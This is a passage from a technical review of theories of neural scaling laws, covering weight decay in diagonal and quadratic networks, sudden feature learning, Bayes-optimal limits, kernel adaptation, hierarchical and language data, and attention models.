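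When the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and there is plenty of data, ridge regression shrinks every coefficient by the same percentage, while the LASSO shrinks each by a fixed amount and sets coefficients smaller than that amount to zero. With a cutoff of 0.1, for example, the LASSO changes coefficients of 1 and 0.05 to 0.9 and 0.

The second architecture is nonlinear because each hidden unit squares its input. The network sums the units with equal output weights, so its output depends on the hidden weights W only through the matrix S = WᵀW. The weight-decay penalty is proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues of S. Training therefore favours a matrix with few nonzero eigenvalues, so the network responds to few directions of the input. Estimating such a matrix is a known problem called matrix compressed sensing.

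In both cases the target has the same structure as the network, its i-th strongest component contributes a variance proportional to i^(−β), and the labels are noisy. The results take the same form for both networks when written in terms of an effective number of examples P_eff, which is P for the diagonal network and P/d for the quadratic one. Each component in the quadratic network is a direction with d unknown coordinates, so estimating it takes about d times as many examples.

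With δ for the strength of the weight decay, in the scaling that Defilippis and colleagues use, the phases are as follows.

| Weight decay | Effective examples | Test error, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | from 1 to a crossover below d | P_eff^(−(β−1)/β) |
| Weak | from the crossover to d | rises as the network fits noise |
| Weak | about d | peak of δ^(−2/3) |
| Weak | above d | d/P_eff |
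| Strong | below δ√d | no learning |
| Strong | above δ√d | (P_eff/(δ√d))^(−2(β−1)/β) |
| Strong | high enough to learn all components | (δd/P_eff)² |

For the quadratic network with β = 2, the harmful overfitting begins near P_eff = d^(4/9). The best weight decay, of order √(P_eff/d) up to logarithmic factors, avoids both the overfitting and the peak. With this weight decay, the error falls as P_eff^(−(β−1)/β) until P_eff reaches d^β, and as d/P_eff afterwards. No method can achieve better rates for this problem, except perhaps by logarithmic factors in the diagonal case.

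A steep slope doesn't necessarily mean a low error. When the weight decay is too strong, the exponent in the sixth row is twice the optimal one, but the error is higher. The curve is steep because the error starts higher and is falling toward the optimal curve.

Kernel regression with noisy labels and the best ridge penalty has the same exponent, (β−1)/β, but only if the order of the kernel's eigenmodes roughly matches the order of the target's components by strength. Here all input directions have equal variance, so the degree limit keeps a rotation-invariant kernel from learning much of a quadratic target until P approaches d². The trained network starts to learn the strongest directions when P is of order d, so it matches the exponent of a well-aligned kernel even though it doesn't start with one.

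These results describe the weights that minimize the training objective, not how long gradient descent takes to find them, so they give no law for time or compute. They assume that the inputs are Gaussian and that the quadratic network has at least d hidden units, a width that makes the minimum easy to reach. The equations come from the theory of the approximate message passing algorithm and have been proved only when P_eff grows in proportion to d at fixed weight decay. Defilippis and colleagues conjecture that they hold more widely, and networks trained with d between 100 and 800 closely matched them.

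### Reading the spectrum of trained weights

For the quadratic network, the theory also predicts the eigenvalues of S after training. The calculation adds a symmetric matrix of Gaussian noise to the target's matrix, subtracts a fixed cutoff from each eigenvalue of the sum, and replaces negative results with zero. The noise level depends on the label noise and the amount of data, and the cutoff depends on the weight decay.

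The resulting spectrum can have three parts: a group of zeros that corresponds to unused directions, a continuous "bulk" of small eigenvalues that corresponds to noise the network has fitted, and isolated eigenvalues above the bulk that correspond to features it has learned. Weaker features stay hidden in the bulk or below the cutoff. The test error likewise splits into contributions from fitted noise, missing features, and inaccuracies in the learned features. The best weight decay removes the bulk while distorting the learned features as little as possible.

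When there is enough data to learn all the features, the isolated eigenvalues merge into a spectrum with a heavy, power-law tail. Earlier studies of large trained networks had linked heavy-tailed weight spectra to good generalization, and Defilippis and colleagues offer their result as an explanation. In their model, the tail is a slightly noisy copy of the target's power law, so a heavy tail is a sign that training has recovered a target of this kind. Forcing such a tail onto the weights would therefore not by itself improve the network.

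### Power laws made of sudden steps

Gradient descent often learns a feature abruptly after a long wait. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) analyzes these waiting times for a teacher network with many neurons, which point in mutually perpendicular directions and have different output weights. The inputs are Gaussian with equal variance in all directions. The activation function is even and its Hermite expansion has no quadratic term, so the first informative term has degree four or higher.

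The missing low-degree terms cause the wait. If the lowest remaining degree is four, the pull on a hidden unit towards a teacher neuron is proportional to the cube of their overlap. In 100 dimensions, a typical random overlap is 0.1, so the initial pull is about a thousandth of its eventual size. If we ignore the slowdown near perfect alignment, the overlap takes about three quarters of the total time to grow from 0.1 to 0.2. The wait is inversely proportional to the teacher neuron's output weight, so the network learns teacher neurons with larger output weights first.

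Ren and colleagues proved that each neuron has a sharp transition time and that many transitions at different times add up to a smooth power law. The calculation resembles the sum of exponentials in the fixed-feature model. Suppose that neuron i contributes i^(−β) to the error until time i^c. At time t, only neurons beyond t^(1/c) still contribute, so the error is proportional to t^(−(β−1)/c). If each neuron's transition time is inversely proportional to its output weight, c = β/2, and β = 1.5 gives an exponent of 2/3. Because the sum hides the shape of each contribution, we cannot tell from a smooth loss curve whether a network learns its features gradually or in sudden steps.

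*Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions* (2025), by Ben Arous and colleagues, studies quadratic units, for which the pull is proportional to the overlap itself and the wait is much shorter. As Defilippis and colleagues point out, both studies assume perpendicular teacher directions, noiseless labels, no weight decay and a number of teacher neurons that grows more slowly than the input dimension, but both follow the training process itself. Ren and colleagues derive exponents for the number of examples, the number of training steps and the size of the trained network.

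The initial size of the weights also affects how visible the steps are. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, expand a layer of interchangeable units around zero weights and find that, for most architectures, the first term is quadratic in the weights. When the relevant data matrices share their eigenvectors, each mode grows exponentially at first and then more slowly as it approaches its limit.

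A mode with growth rate g takes roughly ln(1/ε)/g time units to grow from a small starting size ε. If ε is one millionth, two modes with rates 1 and 0.5 take about 14 and 28 time units, and the loss has a clear plateau between them. If ε is 0.1, they take 2.3 and 4.6, and the two drops in the loss overlap. With many modes, the drops merge into a power law in training time. The approximation relies on small weights, and Ziyin and colleagues do not derive laws for model size, data or compute.

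### How many features the data can support

A long wait during training may come from a weakness of gradient descent or from too little information in the data. To separate the two, Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, replaced gradient descent with optimal Bayesian inference. Their learner knows everything about the teacher network except its hidden weights, and it averages over all the weights that could have produced the data. No method can have a lower average error. In their setting, the number of teacher neurons grows in proportion to the input dimension d, whereas earlier theories mostly assumed far fewer.

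The calculation isolates one neuron and treats uncertainty about all the others as extra noise. A neuron is then learnable if its signal-to-noise ratio,

(P/d) × (output weight)² / (label noise + test error),

exceeds a threshold that depends on the activation function. As P grows, the neurons cross the threshold in order of strength. Each time, the overlap between the learned and true directions jumps from zero to a positive value. Sudden learning can therefore occur even without any limit on computation.

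If the i-th squared output weight is proportional to i^(−β), the number of learnable neurons K follows from setting K^(−β) ≈ d/P, so K grows as (P/d)^(1/β). Each learned neuron adds an error of about d/P, because its direction is not known exactly. The total is

E ≈ K d/P ∝ (P/d)^(−(β−1)/β),

and the neurons that remain unlearned contribute an amount of the same order. This is the optimal law of Defilippis and colleagues again, and *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) had found the same data exponent for targets with a small number of directions. Once all the teacher's neurons are learnable, more data only refines them, and the error falls as 1/P.

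The number K also indicates how wide a trained network should be. Nguyen and Barbier trained networks with the Adam optimizer on a teacher with 200 inputs, 100 tanh neurons and β = 2. With 20,000 examples, P/d is 100 and K is about 10, up to a constant factor. As the networks grew wider, their test error first fell, in line with the predicted N^(−(β−1)), then rose once they had spare units that fitted noise. Networks with a width near K followed the optimal data exponents, except that about the weakest 5% of the neurons remained unlearned even with a lot of data. Nguyen and Barbier cannot say whether this reflects a basic limit of efficient algorithms or their training settings.

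The advice on width may depend on the regularization. In the quadratic network of Defilippis and colleagues, which has at least as many hidden units as inputs, the right weight decay keeps the network from fitting noise, so it does not need to be narrower.

Nguyen and Barbier's derivation relies on unproved assumptions, mainly that different neurons barely interfere with one another and that the combined uncertainty about them behaves like Gaussian noise. The inputs are Gaussian, and the activation function has no quadratic Hermite term. The supporting simulations of the ideal learner started with the K learnable neurons already in place, so they tested the predicted errors and overlaps but not the value of K.

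### How training changes the power law in the features

Many scaling theories assume a fixed power-law spectrum, which is reasonable for random layers. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) finds that a power law in the inputs survives each untrained layer and flattens only slowly with depth. *Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations* (Nakamuta and Teramae, 2026) calculates how training changes the power law.

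They solved an infinitely wide two-layer linear network with as many outputs as inputs. The input variances fall as k^(−α), and the teacher acts on the same directions. Here β again describes the target's variance in mode k, which differs from the notation in their paper. During training, the local exponent of the hidden layer's spectrum around a given mode can pass through these values.

| Stage for a given mode | Local exponent |
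|---|---|
| Before learning has a visible effect | α |
| Early learning | 2α + β |
| After learning, mainly in the first layer | β |
| After learning, shared by both layers | (α + β)/2 |

The early steepening occurs because modes with high variance learn faster. At first, the change in the weights for mode k is proportional to λ_k, and squaring it adds 2α to the exponent. Once the weaker modes catch up, only the target's effect remains. If only the first layer learns, it takes on the target's exponent β. If the layers share the learning, the hidden layer's exponent ends up halfway between α and β. With α = 1.2 and β = 2, for example, the local exponent rises from 1.2 to 4.4, then drops to 2 in the first case or 1.6 in the second.

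The weakest modes always keep the exponent α, because their learned part stays smaller than their initial random part. A trained network can therefore have different exponents in different parts of its spectrum. In the lazy regime, the exponent stays close to α everywhere.

Nakamuta and Teramae also trained a nonlinear network on the same kind of data. Its exponent moved from α to β over a limited range of modes and stayed near α in the lazy regime. They did not test natural data. The exact solution assumes unlimited data, very small training steps and a teacher whose directions align exactly with the principal components of the input.

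The result makes it harder to test scaling theories on trained networks. The time and compute laws of Bordelon and colleagues use the α of the initial kernel, but a spectrum measured after training may reflect β or a mixture of the two. With α = 1.2 and β = 2, the compute exponent for trained features is 0.48. Using the final hidden-layer exponent of 2 instead of α would give 0.40 for the same task.

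## More layers and attention: what has been solved

A random-feature model with several frozen layers is still linear in its trained weights, so theorists can calculate its learning curve as before. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2023), in *Learning curves for deep structured Gaussian feature models*, did this for layers with no nonlinear function between them, which turns the frozen part of the network into a product of random matrices. Suppose there is no ridge and no label noise, the data have a power-law spectrum, and each frozen layer ℓ has more units N_ℓ than there are examples P. The error is then

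E ≈ E_∞ [1 + Σ_ℓ 1/(N_ℓ/P − 1)],

where E_∞ is the error at infinite width. Every frozen layer adds a positive term. In the worked example with α = β = 1.5 and 100 examples, E_∞ is about 14% of the target's variance. One layer of 1,000 units raises it to 16%, and three such layers raise it to 19%. If some layer has fewer units than there are examples, the error depends on the width of the narrowest layer alone.

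The weights in this calculation can be correlated. Correlations on the input side of the first layer have exactly the same effect as changing the data's covariance, so they can help if they strengthen the directions that matter for the target. Correlations in later layers never lower the error of the ridgeless fit. If a later layer's weights have a power-law covariance with exponent 1 + ω, the bracket grows by about ω, which changes the constant factor but not the scaling exponent.

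In a fully connected network with independent Gaussian weights, adding frozen nonlinear layers does not remove the degree limit, because the infinite-width kernel is rotation-invariant at any depth. *Random Feature Representation Boosting* (2025) describes the problem in terms of residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to the representation below it. A useful block would move the representation in the direction that reduces the loss, but a random block's weights are chosen without regard to the loss. The paper's method keeps random features inside each block and fits a linear map from them to the desired direction, which is a convex problem.

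### A target built in levels

To show what trained depth can gain, one needs a target that is hard for a shallow method and easy in stages. Wortsman Zurich, Tabanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery*, built such a target and derived its scaling law. The inputs are d independent Gaussian variables. At the first level, the target forms hidden features z_i, each a random combination of all the Hermite polynomials of degree q in the inputs. There are about d^q/q! of these polynomials. At the second level, it adds up the squares of the features,

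Σ_i λ_i (z_i² − 1)/√2,

with weights λ_i whose size falls as i^(−β/2), so feature i contributes a variance proportional to i^(−β). The label is a function g of this sum.

The learning algorithm works upwards one level at a time. Let F be the vector of degree-q polynomials for one input. The algorithm averages y(FFᵀ − I) over the training examples and takes the leading eigenvectors of the resulting matrix. Because the label depends on z_i², the matrix has an eigenvector close to the combination that defines z_i, with an eigenvalue proportional to λ_i. If the label were independent of F, the matrix would tend to zero. The algorithm then repeats the procedure on the estimated features to find the second-level weights, and finally fits g by ridge regression. These later steps involve far fewer variables and need little data.

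A finite sample adds noise to the matrix, with eigenvalues of size √(d^q/P). Feature i stands out when i^(−β/2) exceeds this level, which requires about

P_i ≈ d^q i^β

examples. The features therefore appear in order of strength. For d = 100, q = 2 and β = 2, ignoring constants, the first takes 10,000 examples and the tenth takes a million. With P examples the algorithm recovers about (P/d^q)^(1/β) features, and the variance of the missing ones gives

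E ∝ (P/d^q)^(−(β−1)/β).

The exponent is the same as the one Defilippis and colleagues found for two-layer networks with trained features, because the task is nearly the same. The target is a quadratic network whose inputs are the polynomials in F, so d^q replaces d. The exponent is the one for noisy labels, even though the labels here contain no noise, because the algorithm computes its matrix only once, from the raw labels, and the combined effect of all the other features then acts as noise for any one of them.

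The target has degree 2q in the original inputs, so by the degree limit a rotation-invariant kernel needs more than about d^(2q) training points. In the example, that is 100 million, while the layered method starts to learn with 10,000.

Wortsman Zurich and colleagues proved matching upper and lower bounds on the data needed for each feature, which is difficult because the eigenvalues of neighbouring weak features lie very close together. However, they proved the power law for β above one only when g is the identity. For a nonlinear g, the proof covers β below one, where the weak features hold so much of the variance that the error barely falls until the algorithm has recovered most of them. Most of the experiments also used β = 0.8, with up to 800 inputs and a number of features equal to the square root of the number of inputs. They confirmed the order of recovery and showed that the sharp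 thresholds blur at this size, but they are a weaker test of the power law.

The larger reservation is that the algorithm is given the degree q and the number of levels, and trains one layer at a time. Wortsman Zurich and colleagues cite earlier work connecting this kind of estimator to gradient descent, but a network trained end to end has to learn the levels during training.

### Hierarchical data and language

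Cagnetta, Wyart and their collaborators had also studied hierarchical data, using artificial grammars in which a few hidden symbols expand, level by level, into long strings. They found that correlations between short substrings and later symbols can be enough to recover the whole hierarchy, and that more data lets a model use longer contexts. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) used this observation to derive a formula for real text that does not require a grammar.

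The formula uses two measurable properties of a text. The first is how fast the uncertainty about the next token falls as one conditions on more of the preceding tokens. If H_n is the remaining entropy given n tokens, the assumption is that H_n − H_∞ falls as n^(−h). The second is how fast the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance n between them, which the theory takes to be n^(−c). In a text of P tokens, chance fluctuations in the measured correlations have a size of about P^(−1/2). Correlations at distance n are therefore detectable only if n^(−c) is larger than this, which gives a usable context of

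n* ≈ P^(1/(2c)).

If a model predicts as well as anyone could from the last n* tokens, its excess loss is n*^(−h), and so

L − H_∞ ∝ P^(−h/(2c)).

As in the hierarchical model, a piece of structure becomes learnable when its signal exceeds the sampling noise. The measured values of h are 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of short generated stories, and 0.265 for a set of Wikipedia articles, so doubling the usable context removes about 20% of the excess loss on the stories and 17% on the articles.

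The predicted slopes agreed well with the learning curves of GPT-2 and LLaMA-style transformers trained from scratch on both datasets, especially for models with long contexts. In a more demanding check, the separate loss curves for each context length fell approximately onto a single curve after rescaling by the two exponents.

The formula has no adjustable parameters, but measuring h requires a trained network, because nobody can estimate the entropy of long contexts by counting. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated h from how the losses of the model trained on the most data fall with context length. The estimate therefore comes from the same kind of network whose learning curve it is used to predict, although from a different feature of its behaviour. Three architectures gave consistent values.

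The theory's crucial assumption is that the network quickly learns everything within its usable context, so that the length of that context limits it. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this to fail for kernels and shallow networks, whose data requirements grow steeply as the context adds input variables. Their experiments support the assumption for transformers, but no one has yet derived it from the architecture. The theory also covers only the case where data is the limiting resource, and gives no exponent for model size or compute.

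### Kernels that adapt layer by layer

Other theorists start from the network instead of the data, and ask what replaces the fixed kernel when every layer of an infinitely wide network learns features. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, showed that the trained network can still be a kernel machine. For squared error, its output follows the usual ridge-regression formula, but the kernel depends on the training inputs and their labels. They derived this both for training with random noise added to the weights, which settle into the Bayesian posterior, and for noiseless gradient descent with weight decay. Without weight decay the result does not hold, because the final function still depends on the initial weights.

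At infinite width, the units in a layer are independent draws from one distribution, and the layer's kernel is an average over that distribution. In the Bayesian version, the distribution of a unit's inputs on the P training examples has two factors. The first is the Gaussian set by the kernel of the layer below, as in an untrained network. The second gives more weight to units whose outputs help reduce the remaining errors, and it depends on the layers above and on the final fit. The final fit in turn depends on the top layer's kernel, so the kernels of all layers must be solved for together. When the feature-learning strength γ goes to zero, the second factor disappears, leaving the recursion for untrained networks.

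Fischer, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks*, describe the same feedback as an interaction between the network's response to small changes and the error signal passed backwards through it. They also found that shrinking only the network's output strengthens feature learning in every layer, which extends the earlier point about output scale to deep networks. *From Kernels to Features*, by Rubin, Fischer and colleagues (2025), presents one of a family of theories in which training changes a layer's kernel but leaves the distribution of its units Gaussian. This simplification makes the equations easier to solve but misses cases in which a few units specialize.

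For deep linear networks the loop has an exact solution. Suppose the training inputs are whitened, and let c_ℓ be the overlap between the kernel of layer ℓ and the labels, equal to 1 at the input. With L hidden layers and noise of strength T in the weights, Lauditi and colleagues obtained

c_ℓ = [1 + γ² c_L/(T + c_L)²]^ℓ.

Each layer multiplies the overlap by the same factor. With three layers, γ = 1 and negligible noise, this factor is 1.38, so the overlaps are 1.38, 1.90 and 2.63. The layers nearest the output therefore align most with the task. A similar order appeared in a five-layer nonlinear network.

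The equations for nonlinear networks must be solved numerically. In every layer, the solver adjusts a P-by-P matrix and a companion matrix for the error signal, and it estimates averages over P-dimensional distributions by random sampling. The version for gradient descent must also simulate all of training, with each step depending on all the earlier ones. The reported tests use about 100 to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. For the five-layer network on 1,000 images, Lauditi and colleagues started the solver from the trained network's own kernels with some noise added. This confirms that those kernels solve the equations, but it does not show that the solver would have found them without starting near them.

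Within that range, the predicted test loss matched that of a two-layer network of 5,000 units on two classes of images. The adaptive kernels outperformed the fixed ones except in a narrow window of very small training set sizes, where feature learning led to overfitting. The theory does not provide a scaling law. The formulas for κ and the learned fractions do not apply, because the kernel depends on the same examples as the fit.

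### Estimating the data requirement without a full solution

Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, gave up on exact kernels and asked only how the number of examples needed to learn a target scales with width and input dimension. They consider a Bayesian network, which starts from random weights and gives more probability to those that fit the data. At a fixed ridge, each example can raise the log-probability of a good fit by at most a constant amount on average. The number of examples must therefore be at least proportional to

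−log(probability that a random network already matches the target).

This probability is far too small to measure directly, so it is estimated by comparing a few possible patterns for each layer. A lazy layer keeps its random features. In a specialized layer, some units align with a useful direction. A third pattern keeps the units Gaussian but amplifies one feature in all of them. Each pattern carries a penalty, and the combination with the lowest total penalty gives the estimate.

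One example is a three-layer network with N_1 and N_2 units in its two hidden layers and a target that is the cubic Hermite polynomial of one direction. If both hidden layers are lazy, the cost is d³, as the degree limit implies. If M units in the second hidden layer instead align with the relevant direction, each adds about d to the cost, for a total of Md. Building the target from the aligned units adds N_2/M, which falls as more units align. The sum is smallest at M = √(N_2/d), where it is of order √(N_2 d). The table adds a third combination and evaluates all three for d = 100, N_1 = 100 and N_2 = 10,000, without constant factors.

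| First hidden layer | Second hidden layer | Examples needed | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy | Lazy | d³ | 1,000,000 |
| Lazy | Some units specialize | √(N_2 d) | 1,000 |
| Some units specialize | All units shift slightly towards the target | (N_1 N_2 d)^(1/3) | 460 |

Widening the first hidden layer beyond about 1,000 units makes the value in the second row lower than the value in the third, so specialization should move from the first layer to the second. Experiments with trained networks showed this switch, and before the switch, the number of specialized units in the first layer grew as predicted. When widths were proportional to d, the learning curves for different d also coincided when plotted against P/d.

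The requirement grows with width because these networks use the standard parameterization, in which wider layers are lazier. Other parameterizations give different estimates, and the bound is uninformative when overfitting is strong. There is also a gap between what can be learned from the data and what training achieves. For widths proportional to d, the estimate is of order d examples, or 100 here, whereas Damian and colleagues argue that learners relying on simple averages need about d^1.5, or 1,000. The Bayesian posterior describes a network after very long noisy training, which may take too long to be practical.

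### Universality and its critics

Scaling laws look alike across architectures, which is surprising if feature learning differs so much between them. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025) proposes that this is because the differences fade as the amount of data grows. The renormalization group is a method from physics that removes the finest details of a system, rescales what is left, and tracks how the system's parameters change as the procedure is repeated. Quantities that shrink with repetition do not affect the system's large-scale behaviour.

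Here the finest details are the kernel modes too weak to learn. The calculation starts with an infinitely wide Bayesian network with power-law eigenvalues and a sizeable ridge. The fraction of each mode that this network learns follows the familiar formula, with a threshold of δ/P. The calculation then adds a weak correction proportional to the square of the total error, which can represent finite width or a small change in the loss function. Finally, it removes the weakest modes and rescales to determine whether the correction grows.

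The main result follows from a rough calculation. If E is the squared error, the ordinary loss contributes a term proportional to PE and the correction contributes one proportional to PE². The ratio of the correction to the ordinary term is therefore proportional to E, so it falls as more data reduces the error. At large P the network approaches the scaling law of the Gaussian process, and the network's details affect only how it approaches that law. Peraza Coppola and colleagues also suggest that a small network with little data and a larger one with more data can lie on the same path, which would help explain why settings tuned at small scale often carry over to large scale.

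The argument breaks down when β is below one, because the target then has so much variance in weak modes that adding data does not bring the total error down in this way. Peraza Coppola and colleagues see this as consistent with the changed time exponent that Bordelon and colleagues found for hard targets, although hard targets are a much wider class that includes every β below α + 1. The two studies agree more closely on a different point, since Bordelon and colleagues found that training the features leaves the exponent for a fixed, reused dataset unchanged.

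Vyas and colleagues, however, found that trained networks had better data exponents than their corresponding kernels, which should not happen if both approach the same law. Either the datasets were too small to reach the universal regime, or feature learning in those networks was too strong to treat as a weak correction. The second explanation seems more likely, because the argument for a shared law assumes that the network is close to its kernel limit, and networks that learn features at infinite width are not.

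In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) question whether scaling laws need power laws in the data. They trained two-layer transformers to predict the next step of a random walk on a graph with 8,192 nodes and about 53,000 randomly placed edges. On such a graph, the walk visits all nodes about equally often, correlations along the walk decay exponentially, and the graph's spectrum contains no power law. The loss above its floor still fell as a power of model size and of the amount of data, with average exponents of 1.03 and 0.75 respectively. An exponential fit had 24 times the squared error of a power-law fit for data, and about seven times for model size.

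The fixed-feature theories do not predict this dependence on model size. When all words are equally common, the threshold equation of Enoch and Dohmatob has the solution Nν = 1 − N/V, where N is the width of the frozen word vectors and V is the vocabulary size. The regret then falls linearly with N, so it stays near its maximum until N is a sizeable fraction of V. A random-feature model with 82 numbers per node would miss 99% of the possible improvement.

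The dependence on data is less surprising. For any graph, a learner that counts transitions between nodes has an excess loss proportional to 1/P, the variance-limited scaling of Bahri and colleagues. Ordinary sampling error can therefore produce a power law in data. The transformers' exponent of 0.75, which means they learned more slowly than the counting learner, remains unexplained.

Barkeshli and colleagues also trained transformers on progressively simpler text, generated by smaller and smaller language models and finally by a bigram model. As the text became simpler, the exponent for model size changed steadily, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. Bigram text keeps the word frequencies of real text, so those frequencies alone cannot determine the exponent for model size.

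These results weaken the inference from a measured scaling law back to a power-law spectrum, but they do not refute the renormalization argument, which starts from the assumption that the data follow a power law. The results also call for some caution, because the power laws are fits with an adjustable floor, tested mainly against one alternative. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that leaving out the floor can lower an exponent by more than a factor of two.

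### Attention

An attention layer combines information from different positions in a sequence. It computes a score for each pair of positions from two learned projections of the tokens. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the layer uses them to average the tokens. The output is far from linear in the parameters because the scores contain products of trained parameters and the softmax is nonlinear.

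The oldest way around this is to leave the difficult weights untrained. *What can a Single Attention Layer Learn?* (2023) draws the weights that produce the attention scores at random, replaces the softmax with ReLU, and trains only the weights on which the output depends linearly. This gives a random-feature model for sequences, with a convex training problem.

Solvable models of trained attention simplify the function the network computes. According to Enoch and Dohmatob, Lyu and colleagues (2025) derived scaling laws for a self-attention model in training time, model size, amount of data and context length. *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (2025) studies networks with many layers of linear attention, which omits the softmax. The network receives example inputs and outputs in its context and has to predict the output for a new input without changing its weights. What it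 learns depends on how much the tasks vary. If the inputs have the same covariance in every context, training builds a correction for that covariance into the weights, and a shallow network is enough when the context is very long. If the covariance is randomly rotated from one context to the next, no fixed correction works, so the network learns to carry out gradient descent on the examples in its context, which takes several layers.

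In the rotated case, the loss has separate terms for limited width and limited depth, just as the Chinchilla law has separate terms for model size and data. This is one of the few solvable models in which depth has its own effect on the loss. In the paper's experiments with softmax attention and the Adam optimizer, greater depth still helped and the scaling looked similar.

The heuristic method of Rubin and colleagues can handle the softmax itself, for one attention layer with H heads (parallel copies with their own weights). Their target multiplies coordinates of two different tokens in a context of length L. A lazy layer needs about Ld³ examples to learn the target, while a layer whose heads specialize needs about √(HLd³). With one head, d = 10 and L = 100, the lazy layer needs about 100,000 examples and the specialized layer about 300. Trained attention layers followed the predicted dependence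 on L and d.

*Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (Yang, 2025) comes closest to the architecture of a language model. It analyzes a transformer with many layers, softmax attention and causal masking, with all the weights trained, for almost any data distribution. Excess error first falls exponentially with compute C, then as C^(−1/7). The upper and lower bounds match up to constants, logarithms and a factor that depends on the problem's conditioning.

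The exponent is small because, in this analysis, training on P examples takes compute proportional to P^7, while noisy labels prevent the error from falling faster than 1/P. The error therefore falls no faster than compute to the power −1/7, and halving it takes at least 128 times the compute. The exponent of 1/7, or 0.14, is not far from the 0.18 fitted to language models, but the agreement is weak evidence for the analysis. The predicted exponent doesn't depend on the data's spectrum or correlations, so it should be the same for every dataset, whereas measured exponents vary between datasets.

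Yang obtains these results by assuming that the network is large enough to be nearly lazy, so the fixed-kernel analysis applies with small corrections. The seventh power of P probably reflects how large and slow a network must be for the proof to guarantee this. Yang notes that the assumption excludes the work on attention layers that learn nonlinear features, and presents the law as a baseline that a theory of feature learning should improve on.

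### The missing combination

The solved cases each leave out something that language models have. The table compares the main ones.

| Theory | Attention | Features | Loss | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wortsman Zurich and colleagues | None | Learned level by level | Squared error | Data exponent |
| Lauditi and colleagues | None | Trained in all layers | Mainly squared error | Kernels and test loss for small datasets |
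| Rubin and colleagues | One softmax layer | Trained | Mainly squared error | Number of examples needed |
| *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* | Many linear layers | Trained | Squared error | Width and depth law |
| Yang | Many softmax layers | Nearly frozen | Squared error | Compute exponent |

No row combines softmax attention in several layers with trained features, and none derives a scaling law for cross-entropy, the loss that language models minimize. Most of the exact results depend on the error signal being linear in the network's output, as it is with squared error. A fixed kernel then gives one independent equation per eigenmode. With cross-entropy, the signal depends on the predicted probabilities of all the tokens, and the modes interact even when the features are frozen.

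Adaptive optimizers cause a related difficulty. Adam rescales the step for each weight, so the tangent kernel no longer determines how the output changes. Describing that change would require a kernel that weights each parameter separately and changes during training.

Finite depth matters because what each layer learns depends on the other layers. The adaptive-kernel equations handle a given number of layers, but only at infinite width, and they require so much computation that they have been limited to about a thousand examples, too few to measure a scaling exponent over any useful range. The theory of Cagnetta and colleagues avoids all these obstacles and makes accurate predictions for real transformers, but it assumes that a deep network learns the structure within its usable context faster than the context grows. A theory of training would have to prove that assumption.
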